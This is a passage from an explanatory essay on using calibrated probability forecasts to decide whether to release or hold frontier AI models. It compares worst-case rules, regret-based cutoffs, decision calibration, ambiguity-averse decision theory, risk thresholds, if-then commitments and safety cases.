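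The same reasoning covers tests of one outcome at a time, such as classwise calibration. In the earlier example with the outcomes none, High and Critical, six forecasts passed all the common checks, but a developer who trusted them lost 1.53 per model. Holding every model, as the worst-case rule does, would have lost 1.5. Classwise calibration allows the true frequencies to be (0.625, 0.25, 0.125) where the forecast is (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), and (0.175, 0.75, 0.075) where it is (0.2, 0.7, 0.1). At those frequencies, releasing either kind of model causes an average harm of exactly 1.5. Errors in the other four forecasts can offset these errors while the average harm from releasing those models stays above 1.5, so no policy can guarantee a loss below 1.5.

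### The price of caution in two experiments

Kiyani and colleagues tested the rule on two public datasets. One records daily use of a bike-sharing scheme, and the decision-maker chooses to provide 0.8, 1.0 or 1.2 times the normal capacity. The other records house values in California, and the decision-maker chooses an investment level of 0.6, 0.75 or 0.9. In both, the payoff is $0.9 \times a \times y$ minus a cost that rises with $a$, where $a$ is the chosen level and $y$ is the number of riders or the house value, rescaled to between 0 and 1.

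The forecaster was a small neural network trained to minimise squared error. If such a network has a linear last layer and training has converged, its errors pass the test $h(v)=v$, so the researchers could use this guarantee without correcting the forecasts. They used 60% of the data for training and 20% to work out the worst-case policy, then compared it with simple trust on the remaining 20%. They also altered the test outcomes in two ways, one for each policy, to create the worst case that the guarantee allows for that policy.

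| Average payoff (higher is better) | Ordinary test data | Worst case for trusting | Worst case for the worst-case rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bikes, trusting the forecasts | 0.474 | 0.393 | 0.402 |
| Bikes, worst-case rule | 0.463 | 0.412 | 0.410 |
| Houses, trusting the forecasts | 0.216 | 0.155 | 0.160 |
| Houses, worst-case rule | 0.207 | 0.166 | 0.164 |

On ordinary data, the worst-case rule reduced the payoff by about 2% for bikes and 4% for houses. In the worst case for trusting the forecasts, it raised the payoff by about 5% and 7%. Kiyani and colleagues call the loss on ordinary data mild, but the gain does not obviously justify it. If these are the only two outcomes a planner expects, the figures give the worst-case rule the higher expected payoff only when the worst case for trusting has a probability above 37% for bikes or 45% for houses.

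The altered outcomes also show only that such damaging departures from the forecasts are possible, not how often they happen. And the penalty for caution may not stay mild in decisions with more lopsided stakes. In the example where only the average is right, caution nearly doubles the loss, from 550 to 1,000, if the forecasts are correct.

### Moving the cutoff instead

Rothblum and Yona (2022), in *Decision-Making under Miscalibration*, suggest a less drastic response for yes-or-no outcomes. They assume the decision maker knows an upper limit on the calibration error and ask how far this should move the cutoff for acting. A developer would face the separate problem of learning that limit.

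They aim to minimise worst-case regret, which is the largest possible gap between the loss from the chosen cutoff and the loss from the cutoff that turns out best in hindsight. Regret counts both wrongly releasing a model and wrongly holding one. Suppose a model has a forecast of 0.6% and the true frequency may differ from it by up to half a percentage point. If the true frequency is 1.1%, releasing would lose 1.1 and holding would lose 1. A developer that minimises its worst-case loss therefore holds the model, although this reduces its loss by at most 0.1. But the true frequency could also be 0.1%, in which case holding would lose 0.9 more than releasing. A developer that minimises its worst-case regret compares these two gaps and releases the model.

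If $c$ is the original cutoff and $\alpha$ is the largest possible calibration error, the best cutoff for regret is

$$\hat c=\begin{cases} c & \text{if } \alpha\le c,\\ 2c-\alpha & \text{if } c<\alpha<2c,\\ 0 & \text{if } \alpha\ge 2c.\end{cases}$$

(A mirror-image formula applies to cutoffs close to 100%.) For a cutoff of 1%, the two approaches give very different answers.

| Maximum calibration error | Cutoff for the lowest worst-case regret | Cutoff for the lowest worst-case loss |
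|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1% | 0.5% |
| 1% | 1% | 0 |
| 1.5% | 0.5% | 0 |
| 2% | 0 | 0 |

When the cutoff reaches zero, the developer ignores the forecast and holds every model. The regret cutoff stays at 1% for small errors because, at that point, releasing a model by mistake can lose as much as holding one by mistake. If the maximum error is 1%, a model with a forecast just below the regret cutoff could have a true frequency of 2%, and releasing it would then lose 1 more than holding it. A model with a forecast just above the cutoff could have a true frequency of zero, and holding it would then lose 1 more than releasing it.

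Larger errors upset this balance, because frequencies can't fall below zero but can still rise. With a maximum error of 1.5%, a model forecast at 1% could have a true frequency as high as 2.5%, and releasing it would then lose 1.5 more than holding it. Holding a model needlessly still loses at most 1 more than releasing it. Lowering the cutoff to 0.5% reduces the largest regret from a wrong release to 1 as well.

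Rothblum and Yona also derive a cutoff for a limit on the expected calibration error. It stays at $c$ while $\alpha$ is below $c$, and then becomes

$$\hat c = 1+\alpha-\frac{\alpha}{c},$$

or the lowest step on the forecast scale if that is higher. For a 1% cutoff, this is almost a cliff. At an expected error of 1% the cutoff is still 1%, but at 1.01% it is only 0.01%. The response is more cautious than for a maximum error of the same size, because an average can hide much larger errors.

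They tried both cutoffs on data from 2,159 patients with traumatic brain injuries, 23% of whom died within six months. A standard statistical model estimated each patient's risk of death and was well calibrated overall. Across 100 random splits of the data, the cutoff based on the expected error improved decisions slightly, while the one based on the maximum error often made them worse. The largest calibration errors were among the few high-risk patients, but the maximum-error formula also made decisions about low-risk patients more cautious, even though the forecasts for them were useful. Both formulas used the actual error on the test data, which nobody would know in advance.

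Caution helped more where the forecasts were worse. The expected-error cutoff improved decisions when the model had learned from only a small share of the patients, but with more training data, assuming a large error did more harm than good. The model also did not take into account whether patients had been short of oxygen before or on arrival at hospital, and it was much less well calibrated for those who had. For some cutoffs, doctors would have done better to ignore its forecasts for these patients. Assuming an expected error of 20% removed almost all of this harm. The later version, *Decision-Making Under Miscalibration* (Rothblum and Yona, 2023), concentrates on such subgroups and assumes a limit on the error in each one.

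The formulas are less useful for decisions about several capability thresholds at once. Kiyani and colleagues point out that a limit on the maximum error means the forecasts are already close to fully calibrated. That is reasonable to assume for a single yes-or-no outcome but hard to establish for many outcomes. Even for yes-or-no outcomes, a developer with a 1% cutoff would have to know the error to within a fraction of a percentage point to tell whether to keep the cutoff or hold everything.

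### Is the rule too cautious?

Developers of frontier models have hardly any resolved cases, so they can vouch for few tests. If they followed the worst-case rule strictly, they might hold every model indefinitely, no matter how reassuring the forecasts were. The example also makes holding look safer than it is, because it fixes the loss from holding at 1. Holding would have a worst case too if the delay led users to switch to a less careful rival's model.

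A developer with better evidence may not need the rule. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) examines whether someone who knows a limit on the calibration error can do better than acting as if the forecasts were correct. If the error is small, trusting the forecasts can't lose much, so a more complicated policy has little to gain. But the expected calibration error gives only a loose limit on this loss. In the example with true frequencies of 1.5% and 1%, the expected calibration error is 1.8%, which would allow an extra loss of up to 1,800, but trusting the forecasts actually adds a loss of 450.

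Decision theory offers some support for considering the worst case. In an experiment associated with Daniel Ellsberg, one urn holds 50 black and 50 white balls, and another holds 100 balls in an unknown mixture. Most people would rather bet on the first urn, whichever colour wins. No single probability for the second urn explains this, because if black has less than a 50% chance there, white must have more. *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1989) showed that such choices can follow a consistent rule, called maxmin expected utility. People might have a set of probabilities in mind and choose the option whose lowest expected utility across that set is highest.

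Gilboa and Schmeidler derived this rule from conditions on a person's preferences. Apart from standard requirements such as transitivity, they assumed two things:

- **Uncertainty aversion.** If two options are equally good, a random mixture of them is at least as good as either one, because it may hedge against the unknown probabilities.
- **Certainty-independence.** Mixing two options with the same sure outcome doesn't change which of them is better.

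They proved that a person's preferences meet all the conditions if and only if the person chooses as if by maximin expected utility.

But the theorem doesn't tell people which probabilities to include. Kiyani and colleagues include every truth that the calibration tests allow. Gajdos, Hayashi and colleagues (2008), in *Attitude toward imprecise information*, call taking the minimum over everything compatible with the information "an extreme form of pessimism", and point out that nothing in Gilboa and Schmeidler's theory requires it. In their own version, the decision maker gives a weight $\varepsilon$ to the worst case and $1-\varepsilon$ to a central estimate:

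$$\varepsilon\times\text{worst-case loss}+(1-\varepsilon)\times\text{loss under the central estimate}.$$

Gajdos and colleagues use a geometric centre of the possible probabilities as the central estimate, but a developer could use the forecasts themselves. When only the forecasts' average is known to be right, trusting them loses 550 if they are correct and 1,550 at worst. If the developer gives the worst case a weight of $\varepsilon$, the weighted loss from trusting the forecasts is $550+1{,}000\,\varepsilon$. Holding everything always loses 1,000, so the developer should do so only if $\varepsilon$ is above 45%.

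Another compromise takes a weighted average of the worst and best cases. *Dynamic Asset Pricing with α-MEU Model* (2025) describes it as a common way to model people with mixed attitudes to unknown probabilities. In the best case for trusting the forecasts, all the capable models are among the 100 that the developer holds, and the loss is 100. Holding everything is better than trusting the forecasts if the worst case has a weight above 62%. But people who choose this way may not follow their own plans. A developer might decide in advance to hold a model if a test gives a certain result, then prefer to release it after seeing that result.

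A third approach, which *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (2026) credits to Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji, assigns a probability to each possible truth and counts bad expected results more heavily than good ones. An unlikely possibility then has little influence on the decision unless it would be disastrous. But the developer needs a probability for each way its forecaster might be wrong, and it would have no more resolved cases to check those probabilities against than it had for the original forecasts.

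## The case for calibrating forecasts to the decision at hand

Full calibration protects everyone who might use a forecast, whatever their options and losses. The argument for decision calibration is that a developer deciding whether to release or hold a model needs less protection, because it has only two options and one set of losses. It needs the forecast errors to average out separately among the models it releases and among those it holds. If they do, the developer can act as if the forecasts were correct, and even the worst-case rule is no more cautious.

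### One test for each action

With a cutoff of 1%, the developer releases every model with a forecast below 1% and holds the rest. Decision calibration sets one condition for each side of the cutoff:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}\{f(X)<0.01\}\,(Y-f(X))\big]=0, \qquad \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}\{f(X)\ge 0.01\}\,(Y-f(X))\big]=0.$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ is 1 when the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise. Among the released models, and separately among the held models, the share with the dangerous capability must equal the average forecast. Individual forecasts in either group can still be wrong.

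With several outcomes, there is still one test for each action. It compares the average forecast probability of each outcome with that outcome's actual frequency, across the cases where the action was taken. For 27 outcomes and two actions, this requires only 54 averages. The six forecasts that passed all the common checks fail this test because only one of them led the developer to release models, so the other five could not offset its errors.

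Zhao, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions*, introduced the idea with the example of a company that sells forecasts of skin disease to hospitals. The hospitals have different treatments and different losses, and the company doesn't know them all. Each hospital wants to know that the treatment that looks best really is the best choice, and how much loss to expect from it. Zhao and colleagues therefore require that a decision maker can work out the average loss of a policy $a$ from the forecasts alone:

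$$\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(a(f(X)),\hat Y)\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(a(f(X)),Y)\big],$$

where $\hat Y$ is an imaginary outcome drawn with the forecast probabilities and $Y$ is the real one. The equation must hold for every set of losses on an agreed list, and for every policy that would be best under one of them if the forecasts were correct.

This requirement is weak if the list contains only one decision maker. Suppose a forecaster gives 100 harmless models a 5% chance of having the capability. The developer holds them and loses 100, exactly as it expected, which satisfies the equation. But releasing them would have caused no loss. *High-Dimensional Prediction for Sequential Decision Making* (Noarov, Ramalingam and colleagues, 2023) uses a slightly stronger definition, which also lets the developer work out the loss from the other action. The pair of conditions for release and hold takes this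 stronger form, and the second condition would show that the 5% forecasts were wrong.

Zhao and colleagues show that older forms of calibration are the same requirement with different lists of decision makers.

| Form of calibration | Decision makers it protects |
|---|---|
| Confidence calibration | Those who name the outcome or say "I don't know" at a fixed cost |
| Classwise calibration | Those who judge whether one particular outcome will occur, or abstain |
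| Full calibration | Everyone, with any losses and any number of actions |

As the last row shows, full calibration is so demanding because it has to protect even a decision maker with $2^k$ possible actions, where $k$ is the number of outcomes. For 27 outcomes that is about 134 million actions, and no developer has that many options for a finished model.

### Correcting a forecaster

Zhao and colleagues also give an algorithm that corrects an existing forecaster for all decisions with up to $K$ actions at once:

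1. Consider every way in which a decision maker with $K$ actions could divide up the forecasts, and find the division with the largest average errors.
2. In each group of that division, use resolved cases to calculate the average gap between outcome and forecast.
3. Add this gap to every forecast in the group.
4. Repeat until no division has an error above a chosen tolerance $\varepsilon$.

If the forecaster serves a single known decision, the first step requires no search, because only the division at the developer's cutoff matters. Suppose 500 models have a forecast of 0.2% and another 500 have a forecast of 0.8%, while the true frequencies are 0.4% and 1.4%. The developer releases all 1,000 and expects to lose 500, but loses 900. The average forecast is 0.5% and the actual frequency is 0.9%, so the algorithm adds 0.4 percentage points to every forecast.

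The forecasts are now 0.6% and 1.2%, which puts the second group above the cutoff. This changes the developer's division, so the algorithm must check again. The 0.6% forecast is 0.2 points too high and the 1.2% forecast is 0.2 points too low. After this second correction, the forecasts are 0.4% and 1.4%, both exactly right, and the developer's total loss falls from 900 to 700.

In general, the algorithm needs at most on the order of $K/\varepsilon^2$ rounds, and the number of resolved cases it needs is polynomial in the number of actions, the number of outcomes and $1/\varepsilon$. It also does not increase the forecasts' squared error, apart from a small allowance for sampling. This limit on error matters because a forecaster who always gives the overall average is also decision-calibrated, and a correction that turned every forecast into that average would be useless.

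Zhao and colleagues tested a version of the algorithm on HAM10000, a set of skin-lesion images in seven categories. A neural network with about 90% accuracy supplied the forecasts, and a hypothetical hospital used them to decide whether to treat. The hospital's true loss was generally much greater than the forecasts implied before the algorithm corrected them, but the two almost matched afterwards.

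They then randomly drew 500 sets of losses for decisions with three actions. Within about five rounds, the gap between expected and true loss shrank, both on average and for the worst of the 500. Dirichlet calibration, an established method, reduced the gap less. The true loss fell only slightly, and the network's accuracy rose by about 0.4 percentage points.

An experiment on ImageNet, a collection of photographs, varied the number of categories from 10 to 1,000. With 1,000 categories, the algorithm still narrowed the gap, but by less, and it needed more rounds and was more prone to overfitting. Dirichlet calibration did far worse with that many categories.

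So the correction mainly helped decision makers predict their losses, and did much less to reduce them. The random losses also came from a bell curve centred on zero, so they rarely resembled a choice in which one mistake is 99 times as bad as the other. The ImageNet corrections used 40,000 labelled photographs, far more cases with known outcomes than anyone will have for frontier models.

### Why the worst-case rule then trusts the forecasts

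Kiyani and colleagues prove that when forecasts are decision calibrated, the worst-case rule chooses the same action as taking the forecasts at face value. This result applies if the developer knows that its forecaster passes the two decision tests and knows nothing else about the forecaster's calibration.

1. The true frequencies among the released models must average out to their average forecast, $\mu$.
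2. Each of these forecasts is below 1%, so $\mu$ is below 1% too. The same reasoning works with several outcomes, because an action that is best for each of several forecasts is also best for their average.
3. As in the proof for bins, the imaginary opponent who picks the truth can do no more damage than by giving every released model the frequency $\mu$.
4. The best response to a frequency of $\mu$ is to release, which is what the forecasts recommended. The same argument applies to the held models.

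The two tests therefore act like two bins that meet exactly at the cutoff.

The forecaster may pass other tests as well, such as being right on average among models with extremely low forecasts. Kiyani and colleagues show that trusting the forecasts is still a worst-case policy, with a proof that compares it directly with any alternative:

1. Trusting the forecasts has the same average loss under every truth that the tests allow. Each held model costs 1, and the released models cost 100 times their average true frequency, which must equal their average forecast.
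2. One truth that the tests always allow is that the forecasts are correct. The worst-case loss of any other policy is therefore at least as high as its loss when the forecasts are correct.
3. When the forecasts are correct, no policy has a lower loss than trusting them.

Write $\mathcal{L}(a,q)$ for the average loss of policy $a$ if the truth is $q$, and $q=f$ for the case where the forecasts are correct. Then

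$$\max_{q}\mathcal{L}(\text{trust},q)=\mathcal{L}(\text{trust},f)\le \mathcal{L}(a,f)\le \max_{q}\mathcal{L}(a,q).$$

Extra tests rule out some possible truths but never $q=f$, so every step still works. Preciado found that a best response to the worst-case truth is not always a safe policy, and the direct comparison also avoids this problem.

The worst-case rule stops being cautious as soon as the tests a forecaster passes include one for each action. Kiyani and colleagues describe this as a "sharp transition", rather than a gradual decline in caution as the forecaster passes more tests. They recommend decision calibration whenever the decision maker can influence how the forecaster is built. A developer that commissions its own forecasts can do this.

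For safety, the most useful part of the proof is its first step, which shows that the average loss from acting on the forecasts equals the loss expected from them. If a developer releases 900 models with an average forecast of 0.5%, it can predict that about 4.5 of them will have the capability and that the total loss from releasing them will be about 450. A regulator could compare that figure with a limit, or an insurer could use it to set a premium, without waiting for the harm to occur. Zhao and colleagues stress this benefit because outcomes often become known late or never, as when a hospital loses touch with its patients.

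Weaker guarantees don't provide this. In the earlier example where only the overall average was right, the forecasts implied a loss of 550, but the true loss could be as high as 1,550.

This guarantee covers only averages. Zhao and colleagues warn that the company selling the forecasts can offer it to the hospital, which treats many patients, but the hospital can't offer it to any individual patient. Similarly, a developer with decision-calibrated forecasts could predict the total loss from many releases, but could not assure the public that its next model is safe.

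### Better policies that the guarantee leaves open

Suppose 600 of the 900 released models have a forecast of 0.4% and the other 300 have a forecast of 0.7%. The forecasts imply 2.4 capable models in the first group and 2.1 in the second, or 4.5 in total. In fact, none of the 600 has the capability and 1.5% of the 300 do, which is also 4.5 models. The forecaster passes the test for released models, and releasing all 900 results in a loss of 450, as predicted. But a developer that released the 600 and held back the 300 would have lost only 300.

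Full calibration would rule out any such improvement. Zhao and colleagues also show that if each decision-calibrated forecast is replaced with the average of all forecasts that lead to the same action, the new forecasts are fully calibrated and lead to the same decisions. Here all 900 models would get a forecast of 0.5%, and no policy based on that single number can do better than releasing them all. The original forecasts still separate the 600 models from the 300, so a policy that uses the distinction may do better.

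Foster and Vohra showed in 1997 that full calibration guarantees the developer could not have done better by replacing one action with another every time it was taken. Noarov and colleagues prove that decision calibration is enough for the same guarantee. Holding all 900 would indeed have led to a loss of 900, but the guarantee does not cover holding only some of them.

Kiyani and colleagues acknowledge this gap and argue that their result closes it, because they compare trusting the forecasts with every possible policy. But they compare only worst-case losses. The developer doesn't know which truth it faces, so holding the 300 is a gamble.

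| True frequencies (forecast 0.4%; forecast 0.7%) | Release all 900 | Release the 600, hold the 300 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4%; 0.7% (forecasts correct) | 450 | 540 |
| 0%; 1.5% | 450 | 300 |
| 0.75%; 0% | 450 | 750 |

Trusting the forecasts gives a loss of 450 in every row, and no other policy guarantees a loss that low. This is a good reason for a developer with no further information to release all 900, but not for one with enough resolved cases to check the two groups separately. That developer should add a test for the 300, which would show that 0.7% is too low, and correct the forecast to 1.5%. Full calibration was not needed to make the loss predictable, but it would have been needed to guarantee the lowest loss that any use of the forecasts could achieve.

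Like multicalibration, the approach of Noarov and colleagues also lets the tests depend on any other facts known at the time, including those the forecast leaves out.

### Decision makers with different costs

Decision calibration at a 1% cutoff gives no assurance at any other cutoff. Suppose a developer holds 100 models, 50 with a forecast of 2% and 50 with a forecast of 10%, but the true frequencies are 10% for the first group and 2% for the second. The forecasts and the true frequencies both imply six capable models in total, so the forecaster passes the test. Then a rival launches a product, delay becomes five times as expensive, and the cutoff rises to 5%. The developer now releases the 50 models with a forecast of 2%, expecting to lose 100. It loses 500, while holding them would have cost 250.

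Kiyani and colleagues show that one forecaster can serve several decision makers if it passes all of their tests. Trusting the forecasts is then the best worst-case policy for each of them. But someone has to list the decisions before the forecaster is corrected. The guarantee does not cover a regulator with a different view of the harm, or a developer whose costs have changed, if the list was drawn up without them.

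Adding a decision-maker to the list can help those already on it. Suppose a regulator thinks misuse would be twice as harmful as the developer does, so the regulator's cutoff is 0.5% rather than 1%. To pass both the regulator's test and the developer's, the forecaster's errors must average out within each of three ranges: below 0.5%, between 0.5% and 1%, and above 1%. The forecasts of 0.4% and 0.7% in the previous example would fail. Correcting them would lead the developer to hold the 300 models and save 150.

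Lengthening the list of tests also adds little error in Noarov and colleagues' method, which makes forecasts round by round, because the error grows only with the logarithm of the number of tests. A forecaster could therefore include a grid of cutoffs, from 0.1% to 10%, to cover every level of harm from delay that anyone thinks plausible.

For yes-or-no outcomes, keeping the total error small within every range of forecasts avoids the need for lists. *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues, 2025) explains that evaluators can check this with a limited number of cases, and that it gives every decision maker approximately "no surprises", meaning a true loss close to the expected one. Keeping the error small also limits how much anyone could gain by adjusting the forecasts without changing their order, such as by changing 0.4% to 0% and 0.7% to 1.5%.

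Some adjustments change the order of forecasts, such as one that raises forecasts of 0.4% and 0.6% above the cutoff but leaves 0.5% below it. If a decision maker may use any adjustment, no finite number of cases is enough to estimate how much they could gain. *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (2026) looks for measures that limit the damage to any decision maker and that evaluators can still estimate efficiently from samples.

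### Small errors and large losses

No real forecaster passes the tests exactly. Suppose the error in each test is at most $\varepsilon$, measured as an average over all models. Kiyani and colleagues prove that the worst-case loss from trusting the forecasts is then at most

$$m\,L\,\varepsilon$$

higher than that of any other policy. Here $m$ is the number of actions and $L$ measures the stakes: how fast the expected loss from an action can change as the probabilities change. In the release-or-hold example $m$ is 2 and $L$ is 100, because each percentage point of probability adds 1 to the expected loss from a release.

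| Error allowed in each test | Bound per model if misuse costs 100 | Bound per model if misuse costs 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 percentage points | 0.02 | 0.2 |
| 0.1 percentage points | 0.2 | 2 |
| 0.5 percentage points | 1 | 10 |

A developer loses 1 by holding a model, so a bound of 1 or more is useless. With such a bound, the developer could lose as much extra by trusting the forecasts as it would lose by holding every model. If misuse causes a loss of 1,000, even an error of 0.1 percentage points is too large.

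The bound is twice as high as it needs to be for this decision. The loss from holding a model doesn't depend on whether it has the capability, so only forecast errors among released models can make the actual loss differ from the predicted loss. With 1,000 models and an error of 0.1 percentage points, the developer could release one more model with the capability than the forecasts implied, which would add 100 to the total loss, or 0.1 per model.

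Full calibration has the same weakness, since the extra loss can also reach 100 times the calibration error. But decision calibration errors are easier to reduce. In Noarov and colleagues' method, the error among released models shrinks roughly like $1/\sqrt{n}$ after $n$ releases. Leaving aside constants and logarithms, reaching an error of 0.1 percentage points would take about a million releases. The randomising forecaster who aims at full calibration would need about a billion forecasts to bring its bound down to the same level. Both numbers are far too large for frontier models, but these methods have to work even if an adversary picks the outcomes, and most forecasters face easier conditions.

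### When the search is too hard

If a forecaster must serve unknown decision makers, somebody has to search for the decision that its errors would damage most. In their 2024 paper on multiclass calibration, Gopalan and colleagues show that this search is intractable when there are many outcomes. Under a standard assumption in complexity theory, they prove that no auditing method covering all two-action decisions can run in time polynomial in the number of outcomes. Such a method would have to find a damaging error whenever the forecaster has a large one, so that somebody can correct it.

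The difficulty comes from the sharp boundary between the two actions. A decision maker choosing whether to release or hold divides the possible lists of probabilities with a flat boundary, releasing on one side and holding on the other. The auditor must find the boundary with the largest errors beside it. Gopalan and colleagues show that a fast way to do this would also give a fast way to find a flat boundary that separates two kinds of noisy data better than chance, which computer scientists believe is infeasible in general. Zhao and colleagues had proved only that a polynomial number of cases is enough. For the search, they used a gradual boundary and a trial-and-error method, without proving that it always finds the worst decision.

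The hardness result matters little to a developer that knows its own costs. Such a developer has only one boundary, so it can compare two averages without searching. A single field with three levels is also small enough to search thoroughly. The result is a problem mainly for a public forecaster who covers many outcomes and wants to promise every developer, regulator and insurer that the forecasts suit their decisions.

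Such a forecaster can settle for a guarantee with softer boundaries, such as projected smooth calibration. The method for auditing it runs in time polynomial in the number of outcomes, but the exponent grows in proportion to one over the permitted error, so an error of 1% would mean an exponent on the order of 100. Gopalan and colleagues also prove, under a similar assumption, that no method can stay fast both as the number of outcomes grows and as the permitted error shrinks.

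Tang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Dimension-Free Decision Calibration for Nonlinear Loss Functions*, instead assume that people choose partly at random, taking each action with a probability proportional to $e^{-\beta \times \text{expected loss}}$. They study people who are averse to risk, such as an investor who gives extra weight to extreme losses. Describing such preferences can take a very large number of features, $m$. They prove that, without the random choice, even checking decision calibration requires a number of cases that grows at least like $\sqrt{m}$. With it, the number no longer depends on $m$. The method still relies on a separate program to do the search.

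With $\beta=10$, a developer following this rule would release a model more than 99% of the time if its forecast were 0.5%, about 73% of the time if it were 0.9%, and about once in 22,000 times if it were 2%. A higher $\beta$ makes the rule more like a sharp cutoff, but also brings back the difficulty that the randomness was meant to remove.

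## The case for deciding without probabilities

Trusting the forecasts, preparing for the worst case and calibrating to the decision all start from a stated probability. Sceptics answer that nobody can produce a probability worth using for the gravest risks of AI. They would base decisions on abilities that a model has shown in tests, or on arguments that outsiders can examine. A separate objection is that minimising expected cost, which the calibration guarantee assumes is the goal, is the wrong aim when a mistake is irreversible.

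### Numbers without a basis

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should ignore forecasts of human extinction from AI. Most risk estimates rest on past cases. An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, but no past event resembles losing control of a superintelligent AI. A good theory can make up for missing cases. Nobody has observed a catastrophic asteroid impact, but astronomers can extrapolate from thousands of small impacts because the process is purely physical. AI risk depends on technical progress and governance, for which no such theory exists.

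That leaves personal judgement, which varies widely. Participants in a 2022 forecasting tournament spent months trying to persuade one another. At the end, a quarter of the AI experts put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, while half of the specialist forecasters put it at 0.38% or less.

Narayanan and Kapoor use a thought experiment to argue that a track record can't show which forecaster to trust on rare events. Two forecasters predict events whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. One always states the true probability. The other does the same but never goes below 1%. To be 95% sure that the first forecaster gets the better Brier score, an evaluator would need on the order of a trillion forecasts. With the logarithmic score, which punishes confident mistakes more heavily, the evaluator would need about a hundred million.

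These numbers are so large partly because the scores mix rare events with all the others. An evaluator who looked only at the 1% forecasts would need a few thousand of them to detect that the events actually happen 0.5% of the time, which is still far more forecasts than anyone will have for frontier models.

Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high. One reason is that people who believe AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers. Another is that the logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty for a forecast of 0% if the event happens, so forecasters who are unsure have a reason to report the high end of their range. The second argument is weaker than it looks because, as the essay's own notes explain, forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the average of their range, and a decision based on expected loss requires that average.

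The essay's argument is narrower than its title suggests. Narayanan and Kapoor object to basing public policy on forecasts, because a government that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification they can't reasonably reject. They accept that forecasts may help companies with their own decisions. They also accept forecasts of milestones such as benchmark scores, where forecasters can build a track record, although the milestones are often defined too weakly to matter. For example, the forecasting site Metaculus gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040, but defined parity by exams in mathematics, physics and computer science.

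As a subject for forecasting, a capability threshold falls somewhere between a milestone and an extinction. Nobody directly observes whether a model has crossed it, so the objection about track records applies almost fully. The objection about missing comparisons is weaker because the event is not unique, since developers finish new models every year.

Narayanan and Kapoor advise governments to choose policies that help even if the risk is negligible. A reader commenting below their essay replies that the risk could also be high, so the policies should be good in that case too. In the release-or-hold example, neither option meets both conditions, because holding is wasteful if the probability is 0.01% and releasing is reckless if it is 10%.

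### Estimates that inform the trigger

In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) would keep probabilities but give them a smaller role. They define a risk threshold as a limit on the acceptable likelihood and severity of harm. In the British nuclear industry, for example, a yearly risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million.

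Risk thresholds are in theory the ideal basis for decisions about AI, they write, because such thresholds concern harm itself rather than a proxy, but in practice the estimates are too unreliable. There is little data from past incidents, and the relevant knowledge is split between companies, which understand their models, and governments, which have intelligence about possible attackers. Companies would also have a reason to underestimate the risk if a low estimate allowed them to release a model.

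They therefore recommend using risk estimates earlier, to help set the capability thresholds:

1. Decide how much risk of each kind of harm is acceptable.
2. Model the ways in which a capability could lead to that harm.
3. Find the level of capability at which the risk would exceed the limit without further safeguards.
4. Use that level to help set the capability threshold, and test finished models against it.

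Even here, the estimate is only one consideration. A company might keep a capability threshold that looks too lax given the estimated risk, because the capability has large benefits or because the company has good reason to doubt the estimate. Koessler and colleagues would also let a high risk estimate for a finished model trigger a milder response than a ban, such as a notice to the board or another round of tests.

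With this approach, people settle what risk is acceptable before a model is finished. Once a model is ready for release, the company has strong incentives to find any risk acceptable. But the approach doesn't make the estimates more accurate. If the estimate behind a capability threshold is ten times too low, the threshold will be too lax for every model that developers test against it.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) confirms that companies still rely mainly on capability thresholds, which capture the possibility of harm but often neglect its likelihood. The paper argues that ordinary cost-benefit analysis is poorly suited to high uncertainty and to harms that are hard to quantify. It describes robust decision making, a method from climate and disaster planning, as one alternative. Planners test each option against many plausible futures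 and several measures of success, instead of calculating one expected cost. Whether this method suits frontier AI is largely untested.

### If-then commitments

Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop if-then commitments in 2023, explains them in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). A developer commits to having safeguards Y in place if a model has capability X, and to delaying deployment or development if they aren't ready. People can agree on such a rule whether they expect dangerous models soon or never, because it requires little of the developer until a model has the capability.

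In Karnofsky's main example, a model can advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of making and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. The person has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no relevant expertise. Once a model can do this, the developer may deploy it only if determined users would reliably fail to get such advice from it, and may store it only where terrorists would be very unlikely to steal it.

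Evaluators can't run the real experiment, but they could ask novices to do the hardest laboratory steps with a harmless substitute. They could also let novices text a human expert, to learn where advice helps most, and then test whether a model gives the same advice. The simplest tests to run are exam questions strictly easier than the real task. A model that fails them probably can't do the real task, but passing them is only weak evidence that it can.

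Because the tests are indirect, Karnofsky suggests a buffer, so that the commitment takes effect when a model comes near the capability. For instance, if better prompting or new tools could double novices' success rate after release, a developer worried about a 10% rate should act at 5%. The EU's Code of Practice requires such a safety margin. According to Ziosi and colleagues, the margin must allow for later improvements to the model, tests that fail to bring out its full ability, and users who get around safeguards. They find that companies often leave the margin out.

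A developer can also write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Koessler and colleagues mention safety cases as a way for regulators to examine the reasoning behind a company's risk estimates. A safety case doesn't have to include a probability. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes three ways to argue that a model lacks a dangerous capability.

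| Argument | Evidence | Where it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| The model is no more capable than one already judged safe | Lower or similar benchmark scores | The new model may be better in one narrow, dangerous field |
| The model can't remove a bottleneck that stops attackers | Tests of that step, such as laboratory work | Experts may have picked the wrong bottleneck |
| The model doesn't help people through a simulated attack | Trials with and without the model | The simulation may be unrealistic or have too few participants |

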